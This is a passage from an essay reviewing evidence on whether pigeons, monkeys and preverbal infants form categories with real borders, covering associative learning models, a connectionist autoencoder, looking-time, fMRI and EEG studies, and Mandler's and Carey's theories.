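If the bird sees a new, fourth picture that contains the shared element, it will predict food at 0.58. If it sees the first picture again, it will predict food at 0.83, because that picture's unique element adds 0.25. The model explains why pigeons do well with new pictures but usually somewhat better with old ones.

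Soto and Wasserman turn predictions into choices by calculating e^(3*V*) for each key, where *V* is the reward the bird predicts for pecking it. The chance of pecking a key is its result divided by the total for all the keys. If the other three keys have predictions of zero, the bird will choose correctly about 65 per cent of the time for the new picture and 80 per cent for the old one.

The same arithmetic explains why variety in training matters. Suppose a second pigeon sees the first picture three times instead of three different pictures. The shared element and the unique one gain weight equally and end at 0.44 each. The bird's prediction of food is then 0.88 for the picture it trained on but only 0.44 for a new one. Real pigeons show the same trade-off. Birds trained with one picture per category reached 70 per cent correct in about five sessions but scored barely above chance on new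 pictures. Birds trained with 12 per category needed more than 20 sessions but got over 55 per cent of new pictures right.

In the shuffled sets, an element that most cats share is paired equally often with each of the four keys, so it doesn't help the bird choose between them. The bird has to rely on elements unique to each picture, whose weights grow slowly because each element appears only with its own picture.

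### How well the model fits

Soto and Wasserman chose settings for the model that worked for one experiment and kept them for all the others. With these settings the model reproduced most of the results above. It also explains a result that is hard to reconcile with the idea that pigeons have a ready-made concept of a person. Edwards and Honig used photographs of the same scenes with and without people. Pigeons learned fairly quickly when the pictures with people brought food, but when the pictures without people brought food, they learned no faster than they learned arbitrary sets. A bird with a concept of a person should be able to use it either to decide when to peck or to decide when to hold back.

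In the model, if pictures of people are followed by food, the elements they share gain weight on every rewarded trial. If the scenes without people are followed by food instead, the rewarded pictures have little in common, and the bird has to learn them more or less one by one. The elements shared by the pictures of people can acquire negative weights only after the scenes have acquired positive ones. Until then, the bird doesn't expect food when it sees a picture of a person, so there is no error to correct when none comes.

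The model also led to a prediction that nobody had tested. A pigeon first learns shuffled sets of pictures by their unique elements. The experimenter then keeps only the pictures that form real categories, such as cats on one key and flowers on another. Because the bird already predicts the food correctly, it should learn nothing about what the cats share and should do badly with new cats. Psychologists call this blocking. Soto and Wasserman's experiments with pigeons confirmed this prediction and a second one about competition between shared and unique elements. In *A Category-Overshadowing Effect in Pigeons*, they report another such effect and add that the model's predictions have held for people as well as pigeons. People presumably have general categories, so evidence that a creature learns from prediction errors doesn't by itself show that it lacks them.

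The model does not fit the data perfectly. The simulated birds did somewhat better than real ones when pictures of people meant no food. In the split categories, the model predicts that pigeons should slowly become less likely to confuse one cat with another late in training. The data did not show this, but the predicted drop was small enough for chance variation to hide it.

A more basic limitation is that the model never processes a photograph. Soto and Wasserman generate the elements at random, requiring only that members of a category be more likely to share them. They therefore assume that trees look alike to a pigeon, and their model explains only how the bird uses that similarity. It is still uncertain what the elements are in a real photograph. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) think that pigeons probably reduce complex pictures to a few visual features or dimensions. Soto and Wasserman's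 2014 review emphasises studies in which many features influenced the birds at once, with each present or absent feature raising or lowering performance by a roughly fixed amount.

Researchers can also measure how similar categories are to pigeons without knowing which features the birds use. A method called multidimensional scaling places two categories close together on a map if pigeons often respond to them in the same way. Wasserman's group used such distances between four categories to predict how fast pigeons would learn to sort the pictures narrowly, for example into people and flowers, or broadly, with people and flowers assigned to the same key. The birds learned the broad grouping first when its two categories were close together on the map, and the narrow one first when they were far apart. The distances therefore have some predictive value beyond describing the sorting they came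 from.

### Rules along one dimension

People often look for a rule, such as "thick stripes on the left key". An influential theory of human categorisation holds that people have two learning systems, a slow one that links regions of a similarity space to responses and a fast one that tests rules they can put into words. To find out whether a learner has the fast system, experimenters use discs that vary in the spacing and tilt of their stripes. In a one-dimensional task, only one property matters, such as tilt. In a combined task, the border between the categories runs diagonally across the space, so the learner must use both properties at once.

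People learn the one-dimensional task much faster than the combined one, but Smith and colleagues reported in *Pigeons' categorization may be exclusively nonanalytic* (2011) that pigeons learn the two equally fast. Turner and Wasserman, in *The pigeon as a machine* (2023), analysed later experiments with the same outcome. Their birds needed an average of 4.25 sessions to master the one-dimensional task and 4.50 for the combined one. With only eight birds, this comparison could easily have missed a modest difference, but the way the birds relearned is stronger evidence.

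Once a pigeon had mastered its task, the experimenters moved the border, so that packing mattered instead of tilt, or the other diagonal instead of the first. The pigeons started with high accuracy on discs whose answer stayed the same, near chance on discs from a part of the space they had not seen before, and far below chance on discs whose answer was reversed. They then improved gradually, whereas a bird that discovered the new rule would have improved on all three groups together. The pattern was the same in the one-dimensional task and in the combined task, where no simple rule was available.

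Turner and Wasserman explain this with a model that has only two adjustable numbers. It covers the space of discs with a grid of points, each of which has a weight for each of the two responses. The influence of a disc on a point depends on how near it is:

nearness = e^(−*d* × (difference in packing + difference in tilt))

The number *d* sets how quickly the influence fades with distance. After the food arrives, each weight moves towards 1 for the correct response and towards 0 for the other, by the learning rate times the weight's remaining error times the nearness. Food thus links some regions of the model's similarity space to one response and other regions to the other. The model closely matched the learning of 24 pigeons on four tasks. In one task, the discs of one category formed a ring around those of the other, and in another the experimenters cut both rings into segments that alternated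 between the categories.

Turner and Wasserman's rule corrects each weight separately, whereas Soto and Wasserman's sums the predictions first. Correcting weights separately would not predict blocking, because a shared element would keep gaining weight even when the unique elements already predicted the food well. The two models therefore cannot both be right about the details. Turner and Wasserman did not compare their model with any alternative, and they suspect that many other associative models would perform equally well. The evidence supports some associative process more strongly than it supports either rule.

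One of the four tasks comes close to testing Newen and Bartels's conditions for concepts without speech. Four pigeons learned two one-dimensional and two combined tasks at the same time, and the background colour indicated which one applied. The same disc could therefore require different responses, much as the parrot Alex gave different answers about a round green object. But to simulate this, Turner and Wasserman gave their model a separate set of weights for each background. If the pigeons learn this way, the background only switches them from one set of habits to another, which would not meet the stricter requirement for such cues.

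### Borders that reward creates

All these birds learned to divide a set of pictures, but the boundaries between their categories were often gradual. In the task with coloured backgrounds, where the two categories met with no gap, the pigeons' accuracy rose gradually with distance from the border. After training with the two rings, the birds were right only about 60 per cent of the time on discs from the gap between the rings, where chance would be 50 per cent. They were more accurate on new discs that lay further from the other category than on the discs they had trained with, an effect known as peak shift. One would expect these results if the birds had learned how strongly each region predicts food, with no definite line between the regions.

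Pigeons may not learn even a gradual category boundary unless they also see unrewarded pictures. Sutton and Roberts gave pigeons food for pecking at 20 pictures from one category and showed them no others during training. In the first two test sessions, the birds pecked about equally at new pictures from that category and at pictures from a category they had never seen. Soto and Wasserman plausibly suggest that the birds were ready to peck at anything on the screen because they had earlier learned to peck at it when it was blank and white, but training with rewarded pictures alone still had not taught them to limit their pecking to the category.

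Monkeys provide the best evidence of a sharp border between categories. Freedman, Riesenhuber, Poggio and colleagues (2001), in *Categorical Representation of Visual Stimuli in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, blended computer images of cats and dogs into a continuous range and counted an image as a dog if it was more than half dog. A monkey saw one image, then a blank screen for a second, and then had to indicate whether a second image was in the same category. The monkeys were right about 90 per cent of the time, even when the first image was near the border.

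The experimenters recorded from single neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain important for planning and control. Some neurons responded similarly to a pure dog and to an image that was 60 per cent dog, but differently to one that was 40 per cent dog. The 60 per cent image is closer in its blend to the 40 per cent image than to the pure dog, so these responses reflected which side of the category border an image was on rather than how close the blends were. The monkey could not know which response it would make until the other image appeared, so the neurons' activity was not simply a plan to move. The category signal also lasted through the blank delay. This partly meets the fifth test, use when the stimulus is absent, although the monkey had seen a member of the category only a moment before.

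The experimenters retrained one monkey with new borders that cut across the original one, so that each new category included both cats and dogs. The monkey's neurons then reflected the new categories and no longer the old ones. Training, rather than the look of the images, had therefore determined where the original border between cats and dogs fell.

The monkeys show that an animal without words can learn a category border that similarity alone does not supply. This would count heavily against the claim that such animals can represent only degrees of resemblance, but Gauker does not make that claim. He suggests that only words require lasting borders, which is harder to test. He could point out that the monkeys' border moved as soon as the rewards changed, and that pigeons adapt just as readily. In one experiment, pigeons learned which ten of 20 faces of the same sex brought food. After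 they learned to sort other faces into male and female, they treated all 20 of the original faces alike, as the new task required.

But people also redraw a border when others teach them to use a word differently, so relearning doesn't show that a border is unstable in Gauker's sense. To show that, the border would have to shift with appetite while the training stays the same. The pigeon experiments don't test this, because they keep appetite roughly constant. Herrnstein and colleagues held their birds at about 80 per cent of normal weight, and Turner and Wasserman held theirs at 85 per cent. But Herrnstein and colleagues noticed that pecking tended to slow during a session, perhaps because the birds were filling up. An experimenter could therefore run a crude version of the second test by showing borderline pictures early and late in a session and checking whether the pecking falls off at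 the same ones.

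## What infants' looking times and brain responses show

The pigeons and monkeys learned their categories from rewards. Psychologists can study young infants without rewards by measuring looking time, because infants tend to look longer at things that are new to them. If an infant has seen a series of cats and then looks longer at a bird than at another cat, the new cat presumably seemed more familiar.

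### Cats, dogs and birds

Quinn, Eimas and Rosenkrantz (1993), in *Evidence for representations of perceptually similar natural categories*, tested infants aged three and four months with colour photographs. Each infant lay back on a parent's lap and saw 12 different cats or 12 different dogs, two at a time, for 15 seconds a pair. The infant then had two ten-second tests, each showing a new animal of the same kind next to a bird. The bird changed sides between tests so that a habit of looking to one side would not be mistaken for a preference. An experimenter who did not know which animals the infant had already seen watched through a peephole and timed its looks.

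The 16 infants who had seen cats spent 64 per cent of their looking time on the bird, and the 16 who had seen dogs spent 62 per cent. An infant with no preference would spend 50 per cent. Another 16 infants did not complete the experiment, mostly because they fussed or cried.

Another 36 infants, who had not first seen a series of cats or dogs, looked about equally at birds and at the other animals, which suggests that infants do not simply prefer birds. Quinn and colleagues also tested whether infants could tell two animals of the same kind apart, because a new cat would not seem new if all cats looked the same to them. They showed 32 infants a single cat or dog repeatedly, then paired it with another animal of the same kind. The infants spent 61 per cent of their time looking at the new one. They could therefore tell two cats apart, yet after a series of cats they found another cat less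 novel than a bird.

This meets the first of the five tests, transfer to new instances. However, the experimenters showed the infants only cats or only dogs, so the infants did not have to pick out the cats from a mixed collection.

Cats and dogs look much more alike than cats and birds, and the results for them depended on which animal the infants had seen first. Twelve infants who had seen cats spent 65 per cent of the test looking at a new dog rather than a new cat. Twelve who had seen dogs divided their time equally between the two. Eighteen infants were tested for a general preference for dogs, which could have produced this pattern, and showed none. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, because there were so few infants and the scores of those who had seen dogs varied widely. This experiment alone would be weak evidence of an asymmetry, but later experiments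 found it again.

Quinn and colleagues suspected that the dogs in their pictures varied more than the cats. Mothers visiting the laboratory rated how typical each animal was, and their ratings were more spread out for the dogs. When the experimenters showed a less varied set of dogs to two new groups of 12 infants, both groups looked longer at a new cat, 63 and 65 per cent of the time. Whether the infants' category of dogs excluded cats therefore depended on which dogs they had just seen.

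The infants seem to have relied mainly on the animals' heads. *Perceptual Cues That Permit Categorical Differentiation of Animal Species by Infants* (Quinn and Eimas, 1996) found that information from the face and head was necessary and sufficient for infants to form a grouping of cats that excluded dogs. *Perceptual categorization of cat and dog silhouettes by 3- to 4-month-old infants* (Quinn, Eimas and Tarr, 2001) found that infants could separate the two animals by their silhouettes alone.

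### Gauker's explanation without borders

Quinn uses two results to argue that infants represent categories. The infants could tell individual cats apart, but they treated a new cat as familiar and a new dog as novel. Quinn concludes that they had grouped the cats on some basis and recognised that the dog did not belong. He thinks infants form these groups during the experiment rather than arriving with them.

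Gauker thinks comparisons of similarity explain the results at least as well. He supposes that infants prefer whichever picture is less like the ones they have recently seen. He illustrates this with a two-dimensional map of cats and humans, but one dimension is enough to show how the explanation works. For example, cats might range from 4 to 6 on some scale and dogs from 2 to 9.

An infant sees cats at positions 4, 4.5, 5.5 and 6, and then a new cat at 5 beside a new dog at 9. The new dog is 4 units from the new cat, while every earlier cat is within 1 unit of the new cat, so the dog stands out and the infant looks at it. A second infant sees dogs at 2, 4, 6 and 8, and then the same two test pictures. The new cat is 4 units from the new dog, but two of the earlier dogs are 7 and 5 units from the new dog, so the cat does not stand out. The new dog falls outside the range of the cats and the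 new cat falls inside the range of the dogs, but neither infant needs to represent where a range ends to respond this way.

Quinn also explains the asymmetry by how widely the animals' features vary, but he describes the category of cats as lying inside a broader category that contains all the dogs. Gauker objects that some dogs should then fall among the cats and not attract longer looks, and Quinn reports no such result. Gauker also doubts that infants would see a cat's eyes as within the range of dogs' eyes if they took the pictures to show animals at their real sizes.

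After seeing several dot patterns, infants as young as three months treat the average of those patterns as more familiar than one they actually saw, although the average is new to them. This suggests that they store a summary of the group, which would favour Quinn's account. But infants who remembered only the individual patterns could also find the average more familiar, because it can be closer to the whole set than one of the patterns is. For example, if the patterns lie at 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a scale, their average is 5, and its mean distance from the four patterns is 2. The mean distance for the pattern at 2 is 3, even when its distance of 0 from itself is included. Quinn and colleagues acknowledge that memories of individual examples can produce effects of this kind.

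Results with pictures of people are harder for either account to explain. Infants who have seen cats look longer at a human, but infants who have seen humans do not reliably look longer at a cat. An explanation based on spread requires the human pictures to be more varied than the cat pictures, but undergraduates judged them to be less varied. Quinn proposed that infants represent people as many separate individuals, who together cover a broad region. Gauker replies that students may be reluctant to call any person atypical, and that if humans cover a broad region, his own explanation works after all.

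*In support of an expert-novice difference* reports that turning the pictures upside down affected only the human half of this asymmetry. A photograph has the same measurements either way up, so they alone cannot explain the infants' response to people. Gauker can say that upside-down people occupy different positions in the infants' similarity space, but he would then need to know how infants see people to predict where they will look.

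### A network trained on ten measurements

Neither Quinn's description nor Gauker's explains how an infant would build up a sense of what is familiar. *A Connectionist Account of Asymmetric Category Learning in Early Infancy* (Mareschal, Quinn and French, 2000) proposed a neural network as the mechanism and tested it on the same pictures of cats and dogs. The network's only input was ten measurements from each picture, including the width of the head, the distance between the eyes and the length of the nose, converted to values between 0 and 1.

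The network was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input as its output. Ten input units fed eight hidden units, which in turn fed ten output units. Because there were fewer hidden units than measurements, the network could not simply pass each number through on its own channel. It had to compress the measurements, and could do so by exploiting regularities, such as wide heads going with widely spaced eyes. After each pair of pictures, the training program adjusted the weights to reduce the network's error:

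error = sum over the ten measurements of (output − input)²

Mareschal and colleagues used this error as a stand-in for looking time. On their account, an infant compares a picture with its internal representation of the picture and keeps looking while it corrects the mismatch. Infants should therefore look longer at pictures that the network reproduces badly.

They trained each network on six pairs of cats or six pairs of dogs, as in the infant experiment, and then tested it on animals it had not met. To make sure that the networks had not merely learned dogs less thoroughly, they also trained 50 networks until every output was close to its target. These networks had the following average errors:

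| Trained on | Error for a new cat | Error for a new dog |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Dogs | 0.41 | 0.35 |

After training on cats, the networks' error was much higher for a dog than for another cat, but after training on dogs, it was only slightly higher for a cat than for another dog. The networks reproduced the infants' asymmetry without category names or any knowledge of animals.

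Nose width helps to explain why. The dogs averaged 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.20, so most fell within two standard deviations of the average, between 0.13 and 0.93. The cats averaged 0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.07, which gives a range from 0.10 to 0.38. Almost every cat's nose was within the dogs' range, but most dogs' noses were too wide for a cat. On all ten measurements together, nine of the 18 cats fell within the dogs' range, while only two of the 18 dogs fell within the cats'. These counts weaken Gauker's objection about dogs that resemble cats, because there were too few such dogs to have much effect on the infants' average.

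The counts also support his main point, because the network has no set error value at which a picture stops being a cat. Its error rises as a picture differs more from those it was trained on. Mareschal and colleagues say that the cat category "excludes" dogs and the dog category "includes" cats, but in the network "excludes" means a large difference in error and "includes" means a small one.

The model also predicted that the asymmetry would persist if infants saw some animals of the other kind mixed in with the series, and an experiment with three- and four-month-olds confirmed this. Mareschal, Quinn and French (2002) used the model to predict that when infants learn the two categories one after the other, learning the second would disrupt memory of the first, to a degree that depends on the order. Infants' looking times matched this prediction too.

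The network's success does not establish that infants of this age work the same way. Mermillod and colleagues (2013) argue that the model has significant constraints when simulating three- and four-month-olds, and that it fits older infants better. The simulations are therefore stronger evidence that a system without borders can produce the asymmetry than that infants have no borders.

### Changing the spread of the pictures

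If the asymmetry comes from the pictures, different pictures should change it. *The Role of Bottom-Up Processing in Perceptual Categorization* (French, Mareschal and colleagues, 2004) used a new set in which the dogs came from similar breeds and the cats from very different ones. The researchers also slightly altered eight pictures of each animal. In the original set, the dogs' measurements had on average 1.63 times the variance of the cats'. In the new set, the cats' measurements had 3.12 times the variance of the dogs', and the cats' range contained the dogs' range.

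The asymmetry reversed both in the network and in three- and four-month-olds' looking times. After training on dogs, the network had a much larger error for a new cat than for a new dog, and after training on cats it had about the same error for both. The infants' asymmetry disappeared with another set, in which one kind of animal still varied more than the other but its range no longer contained the other's. The asymmetry therefore requires one group's range to contain the other's; unequal variety is not enough. Gauker's one-dimensional explanation gives the same result, because an animal well outside the range of the familiar ones will stand out however varied they were.

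French and colleagues also asked ten adults to sort the new pictures, in two sets of 36, into two categories without telling them what the categories were. All ten sorted them into cats and dogs, misplacing at most one picture per set. The infants' groupings had changed with the measurements even though the pictures still showed cats and dogs, which is strong evidence that the infants were grouping by appearance. This also weakens Gauker's worry about the animals' real sizes, because the experimenters could change what infants looked at by choosing pictures by measurements taken from the page.

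Quinn and colleagues called the infants' representations perceptual from the start, in contrast to adults' conceptual representations, which also support inferences about what an animal does. They cited the psychologist Jean Mandler for this distinction. The dispute with Gauker is therefore about whether even a perceptual grouping includes some things and excludes others. The second test requires a grouping's border to stay the same when needs change, but the infants' borders seem to shift even from one series of pictures to the next. French and colleagues describe earlier studies in which infants who had seen domestic cats treated horses and tigers as novel, while infants who had seen various mammals accepted new kinds of mammal and treated only birds, fish and furniture as novel. *From perceptual to language-mediated categorization* likewise notes that how broadly infants group things depends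 on how similar the particular pictures are.

One could reply that an infant forms a new category with a real border for each series. Looking times cannot easily rule this out, because an infant would look longer at a dog whether it had formed a border around the cats or only registered how much the dog differed from them.

### Brain scans at two months

Infants of two months show little or no sorting in their behaviour, but their brains may already respond more similarly to some things than to others. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, measured these responses with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen, while infants lay awake watching pictures. They scanned 130 infants at about two months and 65 at nine months. Excluding recordings with too much movement left 101 of the younger infants and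 44 of the older ones. They also scanned 17 adults.

The infants saw three pictures from each of 12 categories, including cats, birds, trees, towels and food. For each picture, the researchers recorded a pattern of activity across many small volumes of the brain. They calculated how closely one infant's pattern for each picture matched another infant's pattern for every other picture. The results formed a 36-by-36 table, in effect a similarity space for the group. If the brain organises the pictures by category, two pictures of cats should produce more similar patterns than a picture of a cat and one of a towel.

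They did so in the ventral visual cortex, an area on the underside of the brain that adults use to recognise objects. The two cats might simply have had similar outlines, so O'Doherty and colleagues statistically removed the effects of size, elongation, colour and compactness, and the category structure remained. They also compared the table with one in which all the animate things were alike and all the inanimate things were alike. With the four visual features removed, the correlation between the two tables was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. In all three groups, the brain responses to the rubber duck grouped with those to the animals.

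An area further to the side, the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, responds to objects in adults but showed no sign of category structure in the infants. The tables for this area from one half of the two-month-olds had a correlation of only 0.03 with those from the other half. The correlation was 0.30 at nine months and 0.96 in adults. The signal there was about as good as in early visual areas, so the researchers concluded that the area did not yet respond to the differences between the pictures. In *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age* (2026), O'Doherty told The Transmitter that each infant might instead have its own category structure there, which comparisons between infants would not detect.

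The researchers then showed the same 36 pictures to three versions of the same image network: one untrained, one trained on photographs with category names, and one trained on photographs without names. At every age, a trained network matched the similarities among brain responses better than the untrained one did. The infants' brain responses showed similar patterns of agreement with both trained networks. The network trained without names is the fairer comparison for infants who know no words, and learning from images alone was enough for it to capture part of the structure in their brain responses.

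The match does not show how the infants acquired that structure. *Deep Neural Network Models of Infant Visual Cortex* (O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier conference paper from the same group, notes that infants receive tens of thousands of times fewer visual samples than a trained network. The 2026 paper leaves open whether two months of looking is enough to learn the structure or whether some of it is present from birth.

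Neither possibility would make the grouping conceptual. Removing four visual features leaves many others, and the networks' success suggests that more complex visual features account for at least part of the category structure. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* even defines a visual category by appearance, as a set of things that share visual features and their arrangement, as corridors share floors, walls and ceilings. The 2024 paper also compared the infants' brain patterns with the meanings of the category names, estimated from how people use the words in text. The two did not match at two months, but a match had begun to emerge by nine months.

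The title of Nature Asia's press release, *Infants can visually categorize objects at two months* (2026), goes further than the evidence. The scans show that pictures from the same category produced somewhat more similar activity than pictures from different categories, on average across a group, but not that any infant used this similarity to do anything. The researchers had also chosen the pictures partly because they produced strong and easily separated responses in adults, so responses to everyday objects might be less distinct. O'Doherty herself told The Transmitter that the infants can distinguish a cat, "but do they know what that is, what it means?"

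The infants' brain patterns form clusters, as the trios of cards do, but clusters can exist without a boundary between them. The monkey recordings provided better evidence of a boundary because the monkeys saw blends near it, while the infants saw only clear examples of each category.

### Changes that infants miss

Differences that cross a category border should matter more than differences of the same size within a category. Pomiechowska and Gliga (2021), in *Nonverbal category knowledge limits the amount of information encoded in object representations*, looked for a related effect in 12-month-olds. On each trial, an object appeared and a screen hid it for about a second. The screen then dropped to reveal the same object, a different object of the same category, or an object from another category. For example, a duck might be replaced by a different duck or a shoe. The experimenters used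 sensors on the scalp, a method called EEG, to measure a brain wave that grows when infants pay more attention.

Twelve infants saw familiar objects, such as balls, shoes and ducks. Their brain responses were stronger when a duck became a shoe than when it stayed the same duck. When a different duck replaced it, their responses were no different from when the duck stayed the same. Another 12 infants saw unfamiliar objects, such as staplers, padlocks and watering cans, and responded to both kinds of change.

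The unfamiliar objects might have differed more from one another than the familiar ones. The infants may also have known names for the familiar ones, and naming can affect how infants group things. A second experiment dealt with both problems by using the unfamiliar objects again and teaching some infants to sort them without naming them. For two minutes, 12 infants watched videos of a woman placing pictures from two categories on separate shelves, for example staplers on one and guitars on the other. Another 12 watched her mix the same pictures across the shelves. The EEG task then used new photographs of the same kinds of objects.

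The infants who had seen the pictures sorted by category no longer responded when one stapler replaced another, but still responded when a guitar replaced a stapler. The infants who had seen mixed shelves responded to both changes. Both groups had seen the same pictures for the same time, so the difference must have come from how the woman arranged them. The groups were small, and the experimenters excluded 41 other infants across the two experiments, mostly for moving too much. But the same pattern appeared for both familiar and newly taught categories.

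This is better evidence of a category than a longer look at something new. The trained infants were more interested in a guitar than in another stapler, and they also responded to the second stapler as if nothing had changed. The effect extended to new photographs. It also lasted while the object was briefly hidden, so the infants, like the monkeys, partly met the fifth test, use when the stimulus is absent.

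Pomiechowska and Gliga consider two explanations. The infants may have stored a picture of the object that kept only the features useful for telling the categories apart, or they may have replaced the detail with a mental symbol for the category, much like the inner code that Weiskopf proposes. While objects were out of sight, a brain rhythm linked to holding visual detail in memory changed less from its resting level for familiar objects than for unfamiliar ones. Pomiechowska and Gliga treat this as preliminary evidence that the infants used a symbol.

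Gauker could accept all of these results by taking the first explanation. Watching the woman sort staplers and guitars may have taught the infants which features to attend to, which would bring the staplers closer together in the infants' similarity space and leave the guitars far away. The infants would then pay much more attention to a change from a stapler to a guitar than to a change from one stapler to another, even if no border divided the space. The design cannot rule this out, because a stapler differs much more from a guitar than from another stapler, and the infants saw no intermediate objects.

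He could also question how far these infants lacked language, since they had no names for the staplers but already understood some other words. Learning those words might have taught them to treat objects as members of kinds, and they might then have done the same with objects they couldn't name. The experiment shows that infants don't need a word for each category they use, but it doesn't show that infants who had never learned any words would form such categories.

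Pictures like those the monkeys saw would test for a border more directly. Experimenters could blend two unfamiliar kinds of object into a series of equal steps, show infants sorting videos that divide the series at one point, and then swap neighbouring pictures behind the screen. If the training had only drawn attention to certain features, the infants should respond about equally to every step. If they had learned a border, they should respond to the step that crosses it and miss the others.

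## Grouping things that do not look alike

Most of the groupings so far followed appearance. The third of the five tests requires a grouping that appearance cannot explain, and the way infants group toy animals may be one. A toy dog and a toy fish look little alike, but 14-month-olds who have watched someone give the dog a drink are as ready to give a drink to the fish as to a toy cat.

### What things look like and what they do

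Mandler (2000), in *Perceptual and Conceptual Processes in Infancy*, argues that infants categorise by two separate processes. The first automatically computes how alike things look, using details that people cannot consciously access. For example, infants can tell male faces from female ones at about six months, but even adults cannot say how they do it.

The second process recodes what things do. An infant paying attention to a moving dog might record only that it started moving by itself and responded to something at a distance. This description leaves out the fur and the legs, so it also fits birds and fish. Mandler thinks a few such descriptions are enough for a first concept of an animal.

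Mandler (2008), in *On the Birth and Growth of Concepts*, proposes that infants build these descriptions from a small innate set of spatial notions, such as motion, path and container. An infant who watches someone put an apple into a bowl might recode the event as "thing into container". Mandler illustrates the gap between the two processes with a mistake she made. Until she studied the faces around her, she believed that people's eyes were higher than their ears, although a face like that would have startled her. Her concept of a face was wrong even though she had an accurate sense of how faces look, so the concept cannot have been a simple copy of what she had seen.

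According to Mandler's theory, infants have a broad category of animals before they have separate concepts of dogs and cats, even though they can already see the difference between the two. On the traditional view, children first learn what dogs are, then cats, and only gradually form a category of animals.

### Birds, planes, dogs and cats

Mandler and McDonough tested this with small, realistic models. They gave an infant several models from one category to handle, one at a time, and then one from another category. If the infant examined the last model for longer, they inferred that the infant saw it as a different kind of thing.

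From nine months, infants separated model birds from model planes, although all the models had outstretched wings and very similar shapes. But infants between seven and 11 months did not separate dogs from rabbits. They failed to separate dogs from cats at seven months, began to succeed at nine months and succeeded at 11. Three-month-olds had already separated photographs of cats and dogs in Quinn's looking-time experiments.

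Mandler says the older infants seemed to lose the skill because they had begun to interpret the models, and took both dogs and cats to be animals. A simpler explanation is that the models lacked details found in the photographs, particularly in the face. She counters that the models made another distinction easier. Nine-month-olds separated model furniture from model vehicles, whereas three-month-olds had not clearly separated photographs of the two. Missing detail cannot explain that improvement, but the infants' greater age might.

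The order from broad to narrow is also less regular than the theory implies. Infants who failed to separate kinds of animal did separate kinds of vehicle. Mandler suggests this may be because babies in southern California spend so much time in cars. Waxman and Markow found that 12-month-olds separated cows from dinosaurs but not animals from vehicles. They gave infants half as many familiarisation trials as Mandler did, which she thinks was too few for the infants to notice what such varied animals had in common.

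### Drinks for fish and keys for planes

Handling times show only that infants treat two things as different. To find out what infants expect of a category, Mandler and McDonough acted out short events for 14-month-olds. For example, an experimenter gave a model dog a drink from a cup, or turned a key against the door of a model car. The experimenter then put that model away and offered the infant the cup or key with two new models, an animal and a vehicle.

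The infants imitated the action with the appropriate kind of model 67 per cent of the time and with the other kind 11 per cent. After seeing the dog drink, they were as likely to give a drink to a bird or fish as to a cat or rabbit. After seeing someone use a key on the car, they used it on motorcycles and planes as readily as on trucks. With models they had probably never seen before, such as an armadillo and a forklift, the figures were 72 and 13 per cent.

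To test whether the infants were only copying the experimenter with whatever object was within reach, the experimenters acted out some events in both ways, turning the key against the car and then against the dog. The infants still mostly used the key on vehicles. They treated some other actions as suitable for both animals and vehicles. After seeing a model go into a building, they made both kinds do the same.

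Many of their choices were wrong by adult standards. They were as likely to give a doll a drink from a frying pan as from a mug, and as likely to put it to bed in a bathtub as in a bed. But the mistakes stayed within broad groups. In a later study, 14-month-olds groomed hair with a toothbrush but not with a spoon, and hammered with a wrench but not with a cup. The infants had presumably never seen anyone drink from a frying pan or start a plane with a car key, so they can't have learned each pairing separately.

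It is also hard to attribute these broad groups to words. Children of 14 months understand some words, but their parents mostly use names for narrower groups, such as dogs and cups. Mandler assumes that such names help children divide the broad groups they already have. These broad groups are a problem for Gauker's hypothesis that acquiring a concept is the same as learning a word, unless he can explain the infants' choices by similarity alone.

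### Legs, wheels and mouths

Parts might provide that explanation. Haith and Benson suggest that infants first form categories from physical features and then infer other properties. David Rakison and others have emphasised parts such as legs and wheels. A car, a truck and a forklift all have wheels, so an infant may simply have learned that keys go with wheels.

Mandler replies that no single part identifies all animals, because some have legs and others have fins or wings. Adults find it very hard to learn categories with either-or definitions, so she doubts that infants could. This argument is weak, because infants could learn to group animals with different parts by adding up many partial cues, without any either-or rule. According to Soto and Wasserman, pigeons learned to recognise trees this way.

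Her models provide better evidence. Some of the planes had mouths painted on them, like those on Flying Tiger fighters, but infants did not give them a drink. The birds had beaks, and some had no other facial markings, yet infants treated them as animals. Mandler also asks why infants would accept a frying pan if they recognised cups by their parts, though a mug and a frying pan both have a handle and a hollow.

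Mandler agrees that infants use parts such as eyes and wheels to recognise the models, which do not move by themselves. The two sides disagree about whether infants link a mouth directly to drinking, or take it as a sign that something moves itself and link drinking to self-movement. With ordinary models, both accounts predict the same choices. Even a cow on wheels would not settle the matter, because on Mandler's account the wheels might lead infants to misidentify the cow. A better test would use a lump with no recognisable parts. If infants gave it a drink after seeing it move by itself, but not after seeing a hand push it, parts could not explain their choice.

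### Carey on content and format

Infants can see self-movement, so a critic could still call it a perceptual feature. Mandler concedes that her descriptions of movement might count as very abstract perceptual descriptions. But she thinks infants also interpret what they see, and cites Woodward's finding that five-month-olds attend more to the goal of a person's reach than to how the hand moves.

The psychologist Susan Carey, in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), distinguishes a representation's content, or what it is about, from its format. She argues that infants have innate systems, which she calls core cognition, for representing objects, agents and number. These representations have conceptual content because no combination of colours, shapes and movements amounts to the idea of an agent with a goal, and because infants can draw inferences from them. But their format may be perceptual,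 more like a picture or a gauge than a sentence.

If Carey is right, an infant could represent agents in general without words or the sentence-like symbols that Quilty-Dunn looks for. Mandler agrees that the format is not crucial, but she thinks infants construct the concept of an animal by attending to movement, whereas Carey thinks the representation of agents is innate. The results of the imitation studies fit both views, because 14-month-olds have had over a year to learn. A simpler version of the task gave similar results at nine months, but fewer of the younger infants imitated anything.

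### Vaughan's pigeons

Experimenters can rule out appearance as the basis for grouping more thoroughly with trained animals, by choosing the members of a category at random. Zentall and colleagues describe a 1988 experiment in which Vaughan divided photographs of trees into two arbitrary sets. Pigeons got food for pecking at pictures from one set but not the other, and Vaughan repeatedly switched which set earned food, as in the earlier example of the monkey and the juice. Eventually the pigeons needed to see only a few pictures at the start of a session to respond correctly to the rest.

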